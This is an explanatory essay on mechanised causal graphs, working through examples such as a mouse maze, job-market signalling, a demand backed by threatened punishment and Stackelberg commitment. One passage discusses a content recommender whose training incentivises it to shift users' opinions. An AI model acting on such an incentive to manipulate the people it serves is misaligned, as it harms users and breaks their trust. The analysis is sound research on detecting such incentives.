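# Mechanised Causal Graphs and Influence on Another Agent's Decision Rule

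## What a mechanised causal graph shows that an ordinary one does not

A mechanised causal graph is a diagram of cause and effect in which every variable has a second node for the mechanism that sets its value. If the variable is someone's decision, the mechanism is their decision rule. Researchers in artificial intelligence and game theory developed these graphs for situations with several decision-makers, where a change to the environment or to one party's decision rule can change how another party decides.

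Suppose A demands money from B. B pays or refuses, and A, after seeing B's choice, either punishes B or leaves B alone. Punishing B hurts A a little and hurts B more than paying would. If a bank clerk debits B's account by mistake, B has paid once, but B's way of deciding has not changed, and B will still refuse if the same demand comes next week. If A instead convinces B that refusing brings punishment and paying does not, B pays because B now decides differently, and B will keep paying for as long as that expectation lasts. An ordinary causal graph has a node for the payment, which is enough to represent the clerk's mistake. It has no node for how B decides, so it cannot represent A's effect on how B decides.

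The same gap appears on A's side. If A's rule is to punish B for refusing and spare B for paying, and B always pays, then A never punishes. A record of events would contain payments but no punishments, even though B pays because A would punish a refusal.

### Causal graphs and games

In a causal graph, the nodes are variables, and an arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y. X is called a parent of Y. The graph is acyclic, which means that no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends only on its parents, and multiplying these distributions gives the probability of any combination of values for all the variables. *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (Fox, 2024) uses a standard example in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, these both affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether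 it is slippery. There is no arrow from the season to slipperiness because the season affects it only through the other variables.

An intervention sets a variable from outside the system. The intervention do(X = x) deletes the arrows into X, fixes X at x, and leaves every other variable's distribution unchanged. A soft intervention replaces the distribution of X with a new one, which may still depend on other variables.

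Intervening on a variable and observing it can give different answers. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) describes a state that sends explicit warnings when its forces are strong and vague ones when they are weak, facing an adversary that attacks only when the forces are weak. Strength and weakness are equally likely, and the state's payoff is −1 if it is attacked and 1 if it is not. Observing an explicit warning implies that the forces are strong, so the expected payoff is 1. If allies force the state to issue explicit warnings regardless of its strength, the warnings no longer indicate strength, and the expected payoff is 0.

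Influence diagrams have decision nodes and utility nodes (payoffs to an agent) as well as chance variables like the weather. The diagram gives no distribution for a decision, because the agent supplies it. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it acts. A decision rule maps each thing the agent might observe to an action, or to probabilities over actions, and the rules for all of an agent's decisions make up its policy. B observes nothing before acting, so B's rule is a single choice between paying and refusing. A's rule needs an entry for each of B's two possible actions. Multi-agent influence diagrams assign the decisions and utilities to different agents.

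Once every agent has a policy, the diagram turns back into an ordinary probabilistic graph, which determines each agent's expected payoff. A set of policies, one per agent, is a Nash equilibrium if no agent could raise its own expected payoff by changing only its own policy. This condition depends only on what happens when everyone follows their policies, so an equilibrium can include odd behaviour in situations that never arise.

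*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two warehouse robots. A delivery robot moves quickly or slowly, and may break things if it hurries. A tidying robot sees how fast the delivery robot moves and decides whether to patrol for repairs. It is a Nash equilibrium for the delivery robot to hurry and the tidying robot to patrol whatever it sees. Yet if the delivery robot had gone slowly, nothing would be broken, and the tidying robot would earn 5 by patrolling and 6 by staying put. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such policies because it requires a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that can be solved separately, even if play never reaches it. Game theorists use it to discard non-credible threats, which an agent would have no interest in carrying out, such as A's threat to punish in the demand example.

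### One mechanism for every variable

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines a mechanised causal model as one that divides its variables into two sets of equal size, object-level variables and mechanism variables. Object-level variables are the ordinary ones, such as actions, events and payoffs. Each object-level variable V has exactly one mechanism parent, whose value fixes how V depends on its object-level parents. The object-level part of the graph must be acyclic, but arrows between mechanisms may form cycles.

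The mechanism of a decision D is its decision rule, written Π_D, or Π_A and Π_B for the rules of agents A and B. The mechanism of any other variable V is a parameter Θ_V, such as the chance that a machine fails. The probability of a complete state of affairs is still a product with one factor per variable, and each factor now depends on the variable's mechanism m_V as well as its parents pa_V:

Pr(v | m) = ∏ Pr(v | pa_V, m_V)

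The new information in a mechanised graph is in its mechanism edges, the arrows from one mechanism to another. An arrow from Θ_X to Π_D means that changing how X works, while holding every other mechanism fixed, could change the agent's decision rule. Much causal modelling assumes that there are no such arrows. For instance, the physical law relating altitude to air temperature is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. Kenton and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for decision rules, which respond to any mechanisms that affect the agent's payoff.

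Hammond and colleagues model how an agent picks its rule with a rationality relation, which lists the rules the agent might select for each setting of the other mechanisms. Under best response, the list contains every rule that maximises the agent's expected payoff, and there can be several because agents are sometimes indifferent. If two agents best respond to each other, Π_A and Π_B depend on each other, so the mechanism level has to allow cycles. A solution is a set of rules, each of which is on its agent's list given all the others. There may be no solution, one, or many. Where each agent has a single decision and plays a best response, the solutions are exactly the Nash equilibria.

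A mechanised graph lets an experimenter intervene on either a mechanism or an object-level variable. A change to a mechanism is visible to agents that can adapt their decision rules to it, while a change to an object-level variable, made after the rules are in place, is hidden from them. In the papers, these are called pre-policy and post-policy interventions when this holds for all agents.

Hammond and colleagues show the difference on a job market. A worker, equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university, and a firm's automated hiring system sees the degree but not the temperament. A job is worth 5 to the worker, while university costs 1 to a hard worker and 2 to a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard one. Now send every worker to university:

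- If the hiring system cannot adapt, it keeps its old rule, and the worker's expected payoff is anywhere from −1.5 to 3.5, depending on which equilibrium the two were in. At the bottom of that range nobody used to study and the system rejects all graduates.
- If the system can adapt, a degree no longer carries any information about temperament. Hiring a graduate is worth 0.5 to the firm on average and rejecting one −0.5, so the system hires everyone, and the worker can expect 5 minus an average cost of 1.5, which is 3.5.

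Education is equally compulsory in both cases, and the object-level graph of who affects whom is the same. The cases differ only at the mechanism level. Vonk and colleagues leave visible interventions out of their review because, they say, these have no further implications for practical implementation. That is a large omission for a review whose running example is deterrence, since a deterrent works by changing how the adversary decides.

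### The mouse and the cheese

The main example in Kenton and colleagues can be worked out by hand. A mouse sits in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse's position X matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not. The object-level graph is D → X → U.

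A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it lands on the right and the cheese is there, or if it slides left and the cheese is on the left. The probability is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7. Choosing left gives 0.3. The probability for right minus the probability for left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), here 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the best choice depends only on the sign of this difference. If q changes from 0.9 to 0.1, the difference becomes −0.4, so the mouse should go left. It should also go left if only p falls below 0.5, because it then usually ends up on the side opposite to the one it chose. If both fall below 0.5, the reversals cancel and the mouse should go right. If either is exactly 0.5, the choice makes no difference.

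The ordinary graph D → X → U shows none of this, because it is the same for every p and q. The mechanised graph adds the nodes Θ_X for p, Θ_U for q and Π_D for the mouse's decision rule, with mechanism edges Θ_X → Π_D and Θ_U → Π_D. These edges run in the opposite direction to the object-level ones. The cheese comes last in the sequence of events, but its mechanism influences the rule for D, which comes first.

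Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining that the mouse runs the same maze over and over and learns from earlier runs, so no influence travels back in time. Moving the cheese in all the runs is an intervention on Θ_U, and the mouse's habits change in response. Changing something in a single run, after the habits have settled, is an object-level intervention, and the mouse has no way to prepare for it. One could also measure the mouse's decision rule by letting learning settle and then watching many runs, though measuring it exactly would take infinitely many.

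### Agents as systems that adapt

Kenton and colleagues use examples like these to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would set different ones if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, give the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn because water makes the grass green. He would water less if someone replanted the lawn with a grass that needs less water.

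Another approach counts a system as an agent if its behaviour can be described more briefly by supposing that it pursues a goal. Kenton and colleagues object that this approach uses only what the system actually does, so it may count a rock as an agent. They also object that supposing a goal can hardly shorten the description when the whole behaviour is a single left-or-right choice. Their own test depends on what would happen under changed conditions, and even a very simple policy can pass it.

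Under this definition, whether a system counts as an agent depends on where one draws its boundary. A thermostat does not adapt if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, so by itself it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy by trial and error from rewards, the training process adapts to a changed environment, but the policy generally does not once it is frozen. An agent that wants to change a frozen rule therefore has to influence the process that produced it.

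### Recovering the agents from experiments

The definition refers to what would happen under interventions, so one can turn it into an experimental procedure. The procedure assumes that the experimenter can set and measure every variable and every mechanism.

The experimenter first finds the arrows by testing every ordered pair of nodes. To test whether Θ_X affects Π_D, they hold every other variable and mechanism fixed, set Θ_X to one value and then to another, and check whether the distribution of Π_D changes. If it changes for some choice of values, they draw an arrow from Θ_X to Π_D. Holding everything else fixed also breaks any loops, so the method works for cyclic graphs.

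Some of the mechanism edges then get a label. Kenton and colleagues call an edge from W's mechanism to V's mechanism terminal if it passes two tests, both of which use interventions that make a variable ignore its parents and that any agent present can see:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism when everything downstream of W ignores W. An agent that goes on caring about W in these conditions values W for its own sake.
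- V's mechanism stops responding when everything downstream of V ignores V. This shows that V was adapting for the sake of its consequences, whereas a purely physical dependence would persist.

In the maze, U has nothing downstream, so the edge Θ_U → Π_D automatically passes the test for intrinsic value. If the mouse's position does not depend on its choice, the mouse has no reason to respond to where the cheese is, so the edge also passes the other test and is terminal. The edge Θ_X → Π_D is not terminal, because the mouse has no reason to care about the ice once finding the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse is.

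The game is then easy to read off the graph. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, and a utility if one leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect them, directly or through other decisions and utilities. In the maze, this correctly yields one agent with decision D and utility U.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct game under five assumptions. In plain words:

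- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected cluster, separate from every other agent's, with at least one decision leading to one utility.
- Agents always play a best response, in every situation they could face and after every change to a mechanism. That amounts to subgame-perfect play.
- An agent that is indifferent between rules breaks the tie the same way each time, so it never switches rules for no reason.
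- Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal edges.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way, and agents can take account of the change.

The assumption about best responses is hard for real people and learning systems to satisfy. Without the full set of interventions, the procedure can still find decisions if the available interventions would change the agent's best policy and the agent can respond to them, but it may also report decisions that are not there. The assumption about separate clusters excludes some ordinary situations. If a robot and the human it assists share one utility, the procedure merges them into a single agent. It can also fail to recognise an agent whose choice affects its own payoff only through another agent's decision rule.

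The procedure is most useful when a plausible diagram is wrong. One design for a content recommender tries to remove the incentive to shift the user's actual opinions by rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts. Its proposers used an influence diagram to argue that this works. Kenton and colleagues argue that it depends on where the user model came from. If engineers trained the model on past behaviour, a change in how people's opinions respond to recommendations would change the model, and therefore the recommender's reward and policy. The recommender's decision rule is then sensitive to how people are influenced, and its influence on them counts as goal-directed. If the model came from another source, this chain may be absent, but the influence diagram would be the same. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust this kind of diagram only if no mechanism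 other than a decision rule has incoming arrows.

### Which mechanisms matter to a decision rule

If the object-level graph and the agents' kind of rationality are already known, one can work out the mechanism edges without experiments, using a test called d-separation. The test uses only the arrows to check whether learning about one variable could be informative about another, given what one already knows.

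Two variables are d-separated if the known variables block every path between them, whichever way the arrows point. In a chain (X → W → Z) or a fork (X ← W → Z), information passes through W unless W is known. In a collider (X → W ← Z), information passes only if W, or something W affects, is known. Fox's pavement shows each case. If we know the pavement is wet, learning whether it rained does not help predict whether it is slippery. If we know only the season, rain and the sprinkler are unrelated. If we know the season and that the pavement is wet, ruling out rain makes the sprinkler more likely.

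We can test whether V's mechanism matters to an agent's rule at D by adding the mechanism to the graph as an extra parent of V. For agents that play subgame-perfectly, it matters if it is not d-separated from the agent's utilities downstream of D, given D and what the agent observes at D. This is because an agent choosing an action in a known situation needs only the probabilities of its payoffs given that situation and action. In the maze, Θ_X → X → U is an open chain, so the ice matters and the graph has an edge from Θ_X to the agent's rule. The edge means changing the ice makes a difference to the rule for some settings of the other mechanisms, but not at q = 0.5.

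In the job market example, the degree is a collider because temperament and the worker's rule both point into it. The firm's payoff depends on the worker's temperament, but the firm sees only the degree. Seeing it opens a path from the worker's rule through temperament to the firm's payoff, since what a degree reveals about a graduate depends on which people choose to study. The firm's best rule therefore depends on the worker's, and the worker's on the firm's, so the two rules form a cycle. In a variant that Hammond and colleagues also consider, the firm cares only about the degree itself. That removes the path through temperament, so the firm can work out its best rule without knowing how workers decide.

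Under plain best response, the notion behind Nash equilibrium, a mechanism also matters to an agent's decision rule if it affects how likely the agent is to make each observation. This is because a rule can be a best response while prescribing anything in situations that have no chance of arising. The worker knows their own temperament, so the share of hard workers in the population has no bearing on what a lazy worker should do. But if that share were 100 per cent, a best response could prescribe anything for lazy workers. The edge from the share of hard workers to the worker's rule therefore appears under best response but not under subgame perfection, since a mechanised graph always depends on an assumption about how agents choose.

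### Where the formalism comes from

In his 2002 work on influence diagrams for causal inference, Philip Dawid gave variables explicit parameter nodes. He acknowledged that the parameters might be linked but did not pursue the idea. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch had introduced multi-agent influence diagrams at a conference in 2001, mainly as a compact way to represent and solve games. Their 2003 journal article describes the diagrams in full and gives the d-separation test for whether one decision rule matters to another. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits Koller and Milch with the first synthesis of game theory and Judea Pearl's causal models. Hammond and colleagues are more reserved, because the arrows between non-decision variables in a multi-agent influence diagram need not be causal, so the diagrams cannot in general be used to answer questions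 about interventions.

Hammond and colleagues joined the two lines of work. They put a mechanism behind every variable, drew edges from mechanisms into decision rules, extended Koller and Milch's test to parameters and to other assumptions about rationality, and required the edges to be causal. Their paper came out in 2023, but Kenton and colleagues had already built on a draft in 2022 and allowed edges into any mechanism. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge kept the 2023 version of the graph in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024).

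The definition of a mechanised causal graph is still changing. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) replaces rationality relations with functions, so that each setting of the other mechanisms yields a single decision rule. This means that an indifferent agent's way of breaking ties must be built into its function. Several solutions can still exist, because two functions that depend on each other's outputs may both be satisfied at more than one point. The paper also restricts agents to parameterised rules, which suits AI systems whose strategies are neural networks.

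## Drawing a threat and computing what a commitment changes

To represent a threat in a mechanised graph, one draws the object-level graph, adds the mechanism nodes, decides the mechanism edges, chooses a rationality relation and solves the game. The edges depend partly on the rationality relation, so in practice one chooses the two together. To see what a commitment changes, one intervenes and solves the game again. The procedure comes from Hammond and colleagues. Their examples include the job market and the warehouse robots but no demand backed by punishment, so the graph and the numbers for the demand example are a new application of their definitions.

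### The graph of the demand

The demand example has four object-level variables: B's decision D_B, A's decision D_A, and the payoffs U_B and U_A. A sees what B did, so an arrow goes from D_B to D_A. Both payoffs depend on both decisions, which gives four more arrows. No arrow enters D_B.

Let x be the probability that B pays. A's rule consists of two probabilities: r is the chance that A punishes after a payment, and q is the chance that A punishes after a refusal. Punishment costs A 1 and B 5 whatever B did, so the expected payoffs are:

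E[U_A] = x(3 − r) + (1 − x)(−q)

E[U_B] = x(−3 − 5r) + (1 − x)(−5q)

In the object-level graph, the only arrow between the two decisions runs from D_B to D_A, because B decides first. A's act therefore cannot cause B's payment. If someone forces A to punish on one occasion, after both rules are in place, the probability that B pays is still x. A reader of this graph would conclude that B influences A and not the reverse.

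The next step is to draw the mechanism nodes. Π_B holds the value of x, Π_A holds q and r, and each payoff has a node that holds its table. Hammond and colleagues assume that every agent knows the parameters of the game, so B knows that punishing hurts A.

For agents that play subgame-perfectly, the d-separation test gives the mechanism edges:

- **Into B's rule.** Once D_B is known, the open chain Π_A → D_A → U_B still connects A's rule to B's payoff, so there is an edge from Π_A to Π_B.
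- **Into A's rule.** The only route out of Π_B runs through D_B, and knowing D_B blocks it, so there is no edge from Π_B to Π_A. By the time A acts, A knows what B did and has no use for knowing how B decided.

Each agent's rule also depends on the mechanism of its own payoff, but not on the mechanism of the other's.

The mechanised graph therefore contains the path Π_A → Π_B → D_B. A's rule can affect B's payment through B's rule, even though A's act cannot.

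A threat needs the edge from Π_A to Π_B, but the edge alone is not enough. Suppose A had to act without knowing whether B had paid or refused. The edge would remain, because A's act would still affect B's payoff and, with different payoffs, could change B's best choice. But A would have to punish with the same probability in both cases, so refusing would always leave B better off by 3.

B could also escape the threat through insurance. If an insurer covered all the harm from punishment, the arrow from D_A to U_B would disappear, and A's rule would no longer matter to B. Partial cover that left B with a loss below 3 would keep the arrow but still defeat the threat. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* measures how robust a mechanism edge is by the smallest number of object-level variables one must intervene on to remove it. That number is one for the edge from A's rule to B's.

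### Solving the game under subgame perfection

Applying subgame perfection requires first finding the subgames, which Hammond and colleagues do with subdiagrams. A subdiagram must contain every variable whose mechanism matters to a decision inside it, and every variable on a directed path between two of its members. A subgame is a subdiagram plus specific values for the variables outside it. It is feasible if some set of policies gives those values a positive probability, and subgame perfection applies only to feasible subgames.

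In the demand example, D_A and U_A form a subdiagram by themselves. D_B lies outside it and can take two values, so there is one subgame after a payment and another after a refusal. Punishing B lowers A's utility from 3 to 2 after a payment and from 0 to −1 after a refusal, so A leaves B alone in both subgames.

No subdiagram contains D_B without D_A, because A's decision rule matters to B's. We therefore solve for B's choice last, in the whole game. Since A will not punish, B gets −3 by paying and 0 by refusing, so B refuses and the payoffs are (0, 0).

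A has four rules that involve no randomness, and B has a single best reply to each:

| A's rule | B's payoff from paying | B's payoff from refusing | B's best reply | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never punish | −3 | 0 | Refuse | (0, 0) |
| Punish if and only if refused | −3 | −5 | Pay | (3, −3) |
| Punish if and only if paid | −8 | 0 | Refuse | (0, 0) |
| Always punish | −8 | −5 | Refuse | (−1, −5) |

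The only rule that makes B pay requires A to punish refusals. Subgame perfection excludes this rule because A would not want to punish B once B had refused.

### How the threat survives under plain best response

Plain best response adds an edge from Π_B to Π_A. Each unit of q lowers A's expected payoff by 1 − x. If B is certain to pay, then x = 1 and q does not affect the payoff, so "punish if and only if refused" is among A's best responses. If there is any chance that B refuses, A's best q is 0. A's set of best responses therefore depends on B's rule, and the added edge forms a cycle with the edge from Π_A to Π_B.

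This cycle has two groups of solutions:

- B refuses, and A does not punish refusals. What A would do after a payment can be anything, because B never pays. The payoffs are (0, 0).
- B pays, and A spares B after a payment but would punish a refusal with probability 0.6 or more. The payoffs are (3, −3).

"Pay" together with "punish if and only if refused" is therefore a Nash equilibrium. B pays because A's rule is to punish refusals, and A loses nothing by having that rule as long as B pays. The threat is still not credible, because A would lose 1 by punishing B if B refused.

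The definition of a subgame explains why best response does not rule this out. Hammond and colleagues define subgames relative to the rationality relation, since whether part of the game can be solved separately depends on what the agents need to know. Under best response, B's decision rule matters to A's, so any subdiagram that contains A's decision must also contain B's. The game therefore has no separate subgame after a refusal in which to check whether A would punish.

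Game theorists usually look for non-credible threats in game trees, where each branch is a possible course of play. Hammond and colleagues prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the diagram is also one in the corresponding tree, but the tree can have others, so the diagram sometimes excludes more non-credible threats. Their example is the variant of the job market in which the firm cares only about the degree. The firm cannot see the worker's temperament, so its decision spans branches for both hard-working and lazy workers, and the tree has no subgame smaller than the whole game. In the diagram, temperament has no bearing on the firm's payoff, so the firm's decision has a separate subgame for each possible value of the degree.

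Suppose the firm would gain by hiring graduates but has a rule of rejecting them, so nobody studies. The firm then has no graduates to reject, and following the rule never lowers its payoff in actual play. Subgame perfection allows this rule in the tree but not in the diagram. In the demand example, the tree and the diagram give the same result, because A sees everything that has happened and the tree already puts payment and refusal in separate subgames.

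Whether A's threat is rational depends on the rationality relation used. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is the limit of equilibria in which agents make every possible mistake with some small probability. If B might refuse by mistake with probability ε, a rule of punishing refusals lowers A's expected payoff by ε, so A drops it. Trembling-hand perfection therefore excludes the threat without referring to subgames.

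Hammond and colleagues also allow for agents that accept any rule within some margin of the best. If A tolerates a loss of 1 in each subgame, A may be willing to punish after a refusal, which can make the threat credible. But A may also be willing to punish after a payment, or never to punish, so B cannot infer A's rule from this tolerance alone.

### Four interventions on A

Now suppose that something outside the game fixes A's behaviour, leaving aside who or what does so. It could fix A's act, so that A punishes whatever happens, or A's rule, so that A punishes if and only if B refuses. Either change could be visible to B, who can then adapt, or hidden. If the starting point is the subgame-perfect outcome, in which B refuses and A never punishes, the results are:

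| Intervention | Hidden from B | Visible to B |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the act "punish" | B refuses, A punishes: (−1, −5) | B refuses, A punishes: (−1, −5) |
| Fix the rule "punish if and only if refused" | B refuses, A punishes: (−1, −5) | B pays, A leaves B alone: (3, −3) |

When the change is hidden, B refuses as before and is punished. When B can see that A is bound to punish whatever B does, B still refuses, because the punishment lowers both payoffs by 5, leaving −8 for paying and −5 for refusing. Only the visible rule makes refusing worse than paying.

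The two rows of the table change the graph differently. Fixing the act cuts the arrows into D_A, including the one from Π_A. This breaks the chain from A's rule to B's payoff, so the edge from Π_A to Π_B disappears too. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* calls this kind of change a side effect of an object-level intervention. Fixing the rule cuts the arrows into Π_A instead. A's rule no longer depends on what would be best for A, but A's act still responds to B's act, and B's rule can still respond to A's rule.

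All four cases fit the scheme in which visible interventions change mechanisms and hidden ones change object-level variables. Making the act visible amounts to fixing the rule "always punish", and hiding the rule amounts to a soft intervention on D_A. Hammond and colleagues stress that visibility depends on what agents know when they choose their rules, not on the order of play. B can therefore see A's rule even though A acts last.

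The result of a hidden intervention depends on what B was already doing. Under plain best response, A and B might start in the equilibrium in which B pays. Fixing the act "punish" without B's knowledge then gives (2, −8), since B pays and A punishes anyway. Fixing the rule instead changes nothing, so the payoffs remain (3, −3). The visible interventions have the same result whichever equilibrium A and B start in, because once A's rule is settled, B faces an ordinary decision problem with one best answer.

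A's rule can work even if A does not always punish refusal. B prefers to pay when −3 − 5r > −5q, which simplifies to q − r > 0.6. If A never punishes after a payment (r = 0), B pays when q exceeds 0.6 and is indifferent when q is exactly 0.6. This threshold is the size of the demand divided by the harm of punishment, 3/5.

A's payoff jumps at this threshold. If q is above it, B pays and A gets 3, however high q is. If q is below it, B refuses and A gets −q, which is worse than the 0 A gets with no commitment. The threat's effect also depends on how safe B is after paying. If A punishes 20 per cent of payers, B pays only if A punishes more than 80 per cent of refusals. If A punishes 40 per cent of payers or more, even punishing every refusal is not enough to make B pay.

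The same arithmetic applies when B doubts whether the commitment is real. Suppose B assigns probability q to A being bound by the rule, and expects an unbound A to leave B alone. B's expected loss from refusing is then 5q, so B pays if q is above 0.6.

### Changes that only some agents can see

With two agents and one change, we only need to know whether B can see the change, but larger cases require specifying which changes each agent can see. In the job market, the worker might have another job offer unknown to the firm, while the firm has new hiring quotas unknown to the worker. Earlier work on causal games assumed that an intervention was visible to every agent or to none. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* removes this assumption, so each agent can respond to its own subset of the changes.

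Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge prove that any causal intervention on a game is a combination of four basic operations: fixing an object-level variable, fixing a mechanism, adding an object-level variable, and removing one. "Fixing" includes soft interventions. The simplest proof is to add all the variables of the new game, remove all those of the old one, and attach the new rationality relations. This uses more operations than necessary but is easy to follow.

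The order of operations matters because, if two operations set the same variable to different values, the later one determines its value. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge use this to deal with partial visibility. They prove that one can always arrange the operations in stages so that, for each agent, the game at some stage is exactly as that agent believes it to be. This sometimes requires undoing a change that one agent has seen, then making a change for the next agent.

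Their algorithm then works as follows:

1. Apply the changes that belong to the current stage.
2. Solve the game as it now stands, using the chosen rationality relation.
3. Fix the decision rules of the agents who will see no further changes.
4. Move to the next stage, and after the last one compute the outcome from the rules and the final state of the game.

The published pseudocode lists the solving step before the changes of the same stage, but the paper's definition of visibility and its examples require the changes to come first, as they do here. The algorithm also picks one solution at random when there are several, whereas Hammond and colleagues report the answer for every solution. In the demand example under plain best response, a hidden commitment could therefore give A either −1 or 3, depending on which equilibrium the algorithm picks for B.

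In one of the paper's examples, a reward does harm because only one person knows about it. Alice and Bob are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −5. Someone changes the game so that both go free if both cooperate, but only Alice learns of it. Alice now sees two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Bob still sees only mutual defection, so he defects. If Alice is equally likely to cooperate or defect, the expected total is ½(−5) + ½(−4) = −4.5, compared with −4 before the reward.

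This situation can arise in two ways. The reward may be real but unknown to Bob, or someone may announce it to Alice and withdraw it once she has settled on her rule, in which case she has responded to a change that no longer exists.

The same device can represent a bluff. In the demand example, the modeller fixes A's rule at "punish if and only if refused", lets B respond, and then lets A do whatever is best at the time. B pays, A leaves B alone, and the payoffs are (3, −3), just as with a real commitment. The two cases would differ only after a refusal, when a committed A would punish and a bluffing A would not. An intervention is therefore visible if B responds to it, even if it doesn't last.

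### What a commitment is worth to the leader

Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge represent a commitment as an intervention that fixes the leader's decision rule and cuts every arrow into it. The follower then responds to the fixed rule. Game theorists call a game with one leader and one follower a Stackelberg game. The paper's example comes from work by Joshua Letchford and Vincent Conitzer in 2010. The leader chooses top or bottom and the follower chooses left or right, without seeing the leader's choice. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's:

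| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Without commitment, the leader plays top, which is better by 1 whatever the follower does. The follower's best reply is left, so the leader gets 2 and the follower gets 1. This is the only Nash equilibrium.

If the leader visibly commits to bottom, the follower gets 0 from left and 2 from right, so it plays right. The leader then gets 3 and the follower gets 2, which is more than either got before. The leader gains by giving up top, even though top was better for it whatever the follower played, because the follower no longer has to guard against top.

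The leader can do better still by committing to a random mixture. Let p be the probability of top. The follower expects p from left and 2(1 − p) from right, so it prefers right when p is below 2/3. While the follower plays right, the leader expects 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p. An even mix gives the leader 3.5, and the leader's payoff rises with p to 11/3, or about 3.67, at p = 2/3. If p goes above 2/3, the follower switches to left and the leader's payoff drops to 1 + p, which is at most 2.

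When p is exactly 2/3, the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 11/3 only if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour. If the follower chose left instead, the leader would get 5/3. A leader that cannot rely on the tie-break can choose p slightly below 2/3 and get almost 11/3.

The follower's benefit disappears as the leader's commitment becomes better for the leader. The follower gets 2 when the leader commits to bottom, 1 when the leader mixes evenly, and 2/3 at the leader's best mixture, which is less than the 1 it gets with no commitment. So whether a commitment helps both sides depends on which rule the leader fixes, and a leader that cares only about its own payoff has no reason to choose a rule that also helps the follower.

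As in the demand example, the commitment helps the leader only if the follower knows about it. If the leader is committed to bottom and the follower does not know, the follower plays left as before. The leader then gets 1 according to the payoffs in the table, although the paper gives this figure as 2. A hidden commitment therefore leaves the leader worse off than no commitment, while a visible one gives the leader 3. Likewise, in the demand example A gets −1 with the hidden rule, 0 without commitment and 3 with the visible rule.

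The games differ in two ways. First, the paper describes the first mover as the leader, whereas A moves last in the demand example. A can still have the leader's advantage, because that advantage depends on A's rule being in place when B settles on a rule. Second, commitment affects payoffs differently. The leader in the Stackelberg game sometimes plays bottom, and each time it gets 1 less than it would by playing top against the same reply. It therefore wants to play bottom only as often as it must to keep the follower on right. A's threat doesn't reduce A's payoff when it succeeds, because A never has to punish, so A has no reason to keep q close to the threshold.

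### How far the computation goes

These games are small enough to solve by hand, but larger ones can be very hard to solve. Fox shows that finding a Nash equilibrium in a multi-agent influence diagram is at least as hard as finding one in an ordinary payoff table, which has no known fast general method. Even when every other agent's rules are fixed, working out whether one agent can reach a given payoff is hard in general. The number of possible policies can be enormous, and computing the probabilities that one policy produces can also be slow.

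Some structures make the problem easier. Probabilities are quicker to compute in graphs that are close to trees, and best responses are quicker to find if the agent has few decisions. Fox also proves that if the decision rules form no cycle under subgame perfection, and each decision depends on only a few observations, one can find an equilibrium efficiently whenever one can find best responses efficiently. The demand example has no such cycle, so we could solve A's decision first and then B's. In the Stackelberg game the two rules do form a cycle, but a visible commitment breaks it and leaves the follower with a single-agent problem.

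Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge acknowledge that their algorithm is intractable in general. Their only examples are teaching examples, and they leave tests on larger games to future work.

Hammond and colleagues also build a simplified model of the British home insurance market, using data from 2013 to 2018. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, had proposed banning insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. Insurers would know about the ban before setting their prices, so it is a visible intervention on their decision rules. The ban narrows the set of rules they can choose from, whereas a commitment would fix a single rule.

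The model has two firms, each of which pays £206 to provide a policy. Switching costs a customer £38, and 28 per cent of customers never switch. Without the ban, the firms charge new customers £206 and renewing customers £244. With the ban, the larger firm charges everyone £288 and the smaller one £250. Renewing customers pay more under the ban in the model because the firms earn more from customers who will not leave than they would by competing for the rest. The regulator had expected renewing customers to pay less. If the regulator also eliminated the cost of switching, both firms would charge £224.

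## When an agent chooses its rule for its effect on another's rule

In the calculations so far, something outside the game fixed A's rule and B responded to it. A real threatener chooses its own rule because of how B will respond. Neither best response nor subgame perfection can represent this choice, because under both of them an agent chooses its best rule taking the other agents' rules as given.

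### An effect that best responders ignore

Kenton and colleagues meet this problem in an example with two agents who make one decision each. B's act affects both agents' payoffs. A's act affects B's payoff but not A's own, so no chain of object-level arrows leads from D_A to U_A. The mechanised graph does contain a route from A's rule to A's payoff:

Π_A → Π_B → D_B → U_A

B's best rule depends on what A tends to do, and A's payoff depends on what B does, so A could choose its rule to influence B's rule.

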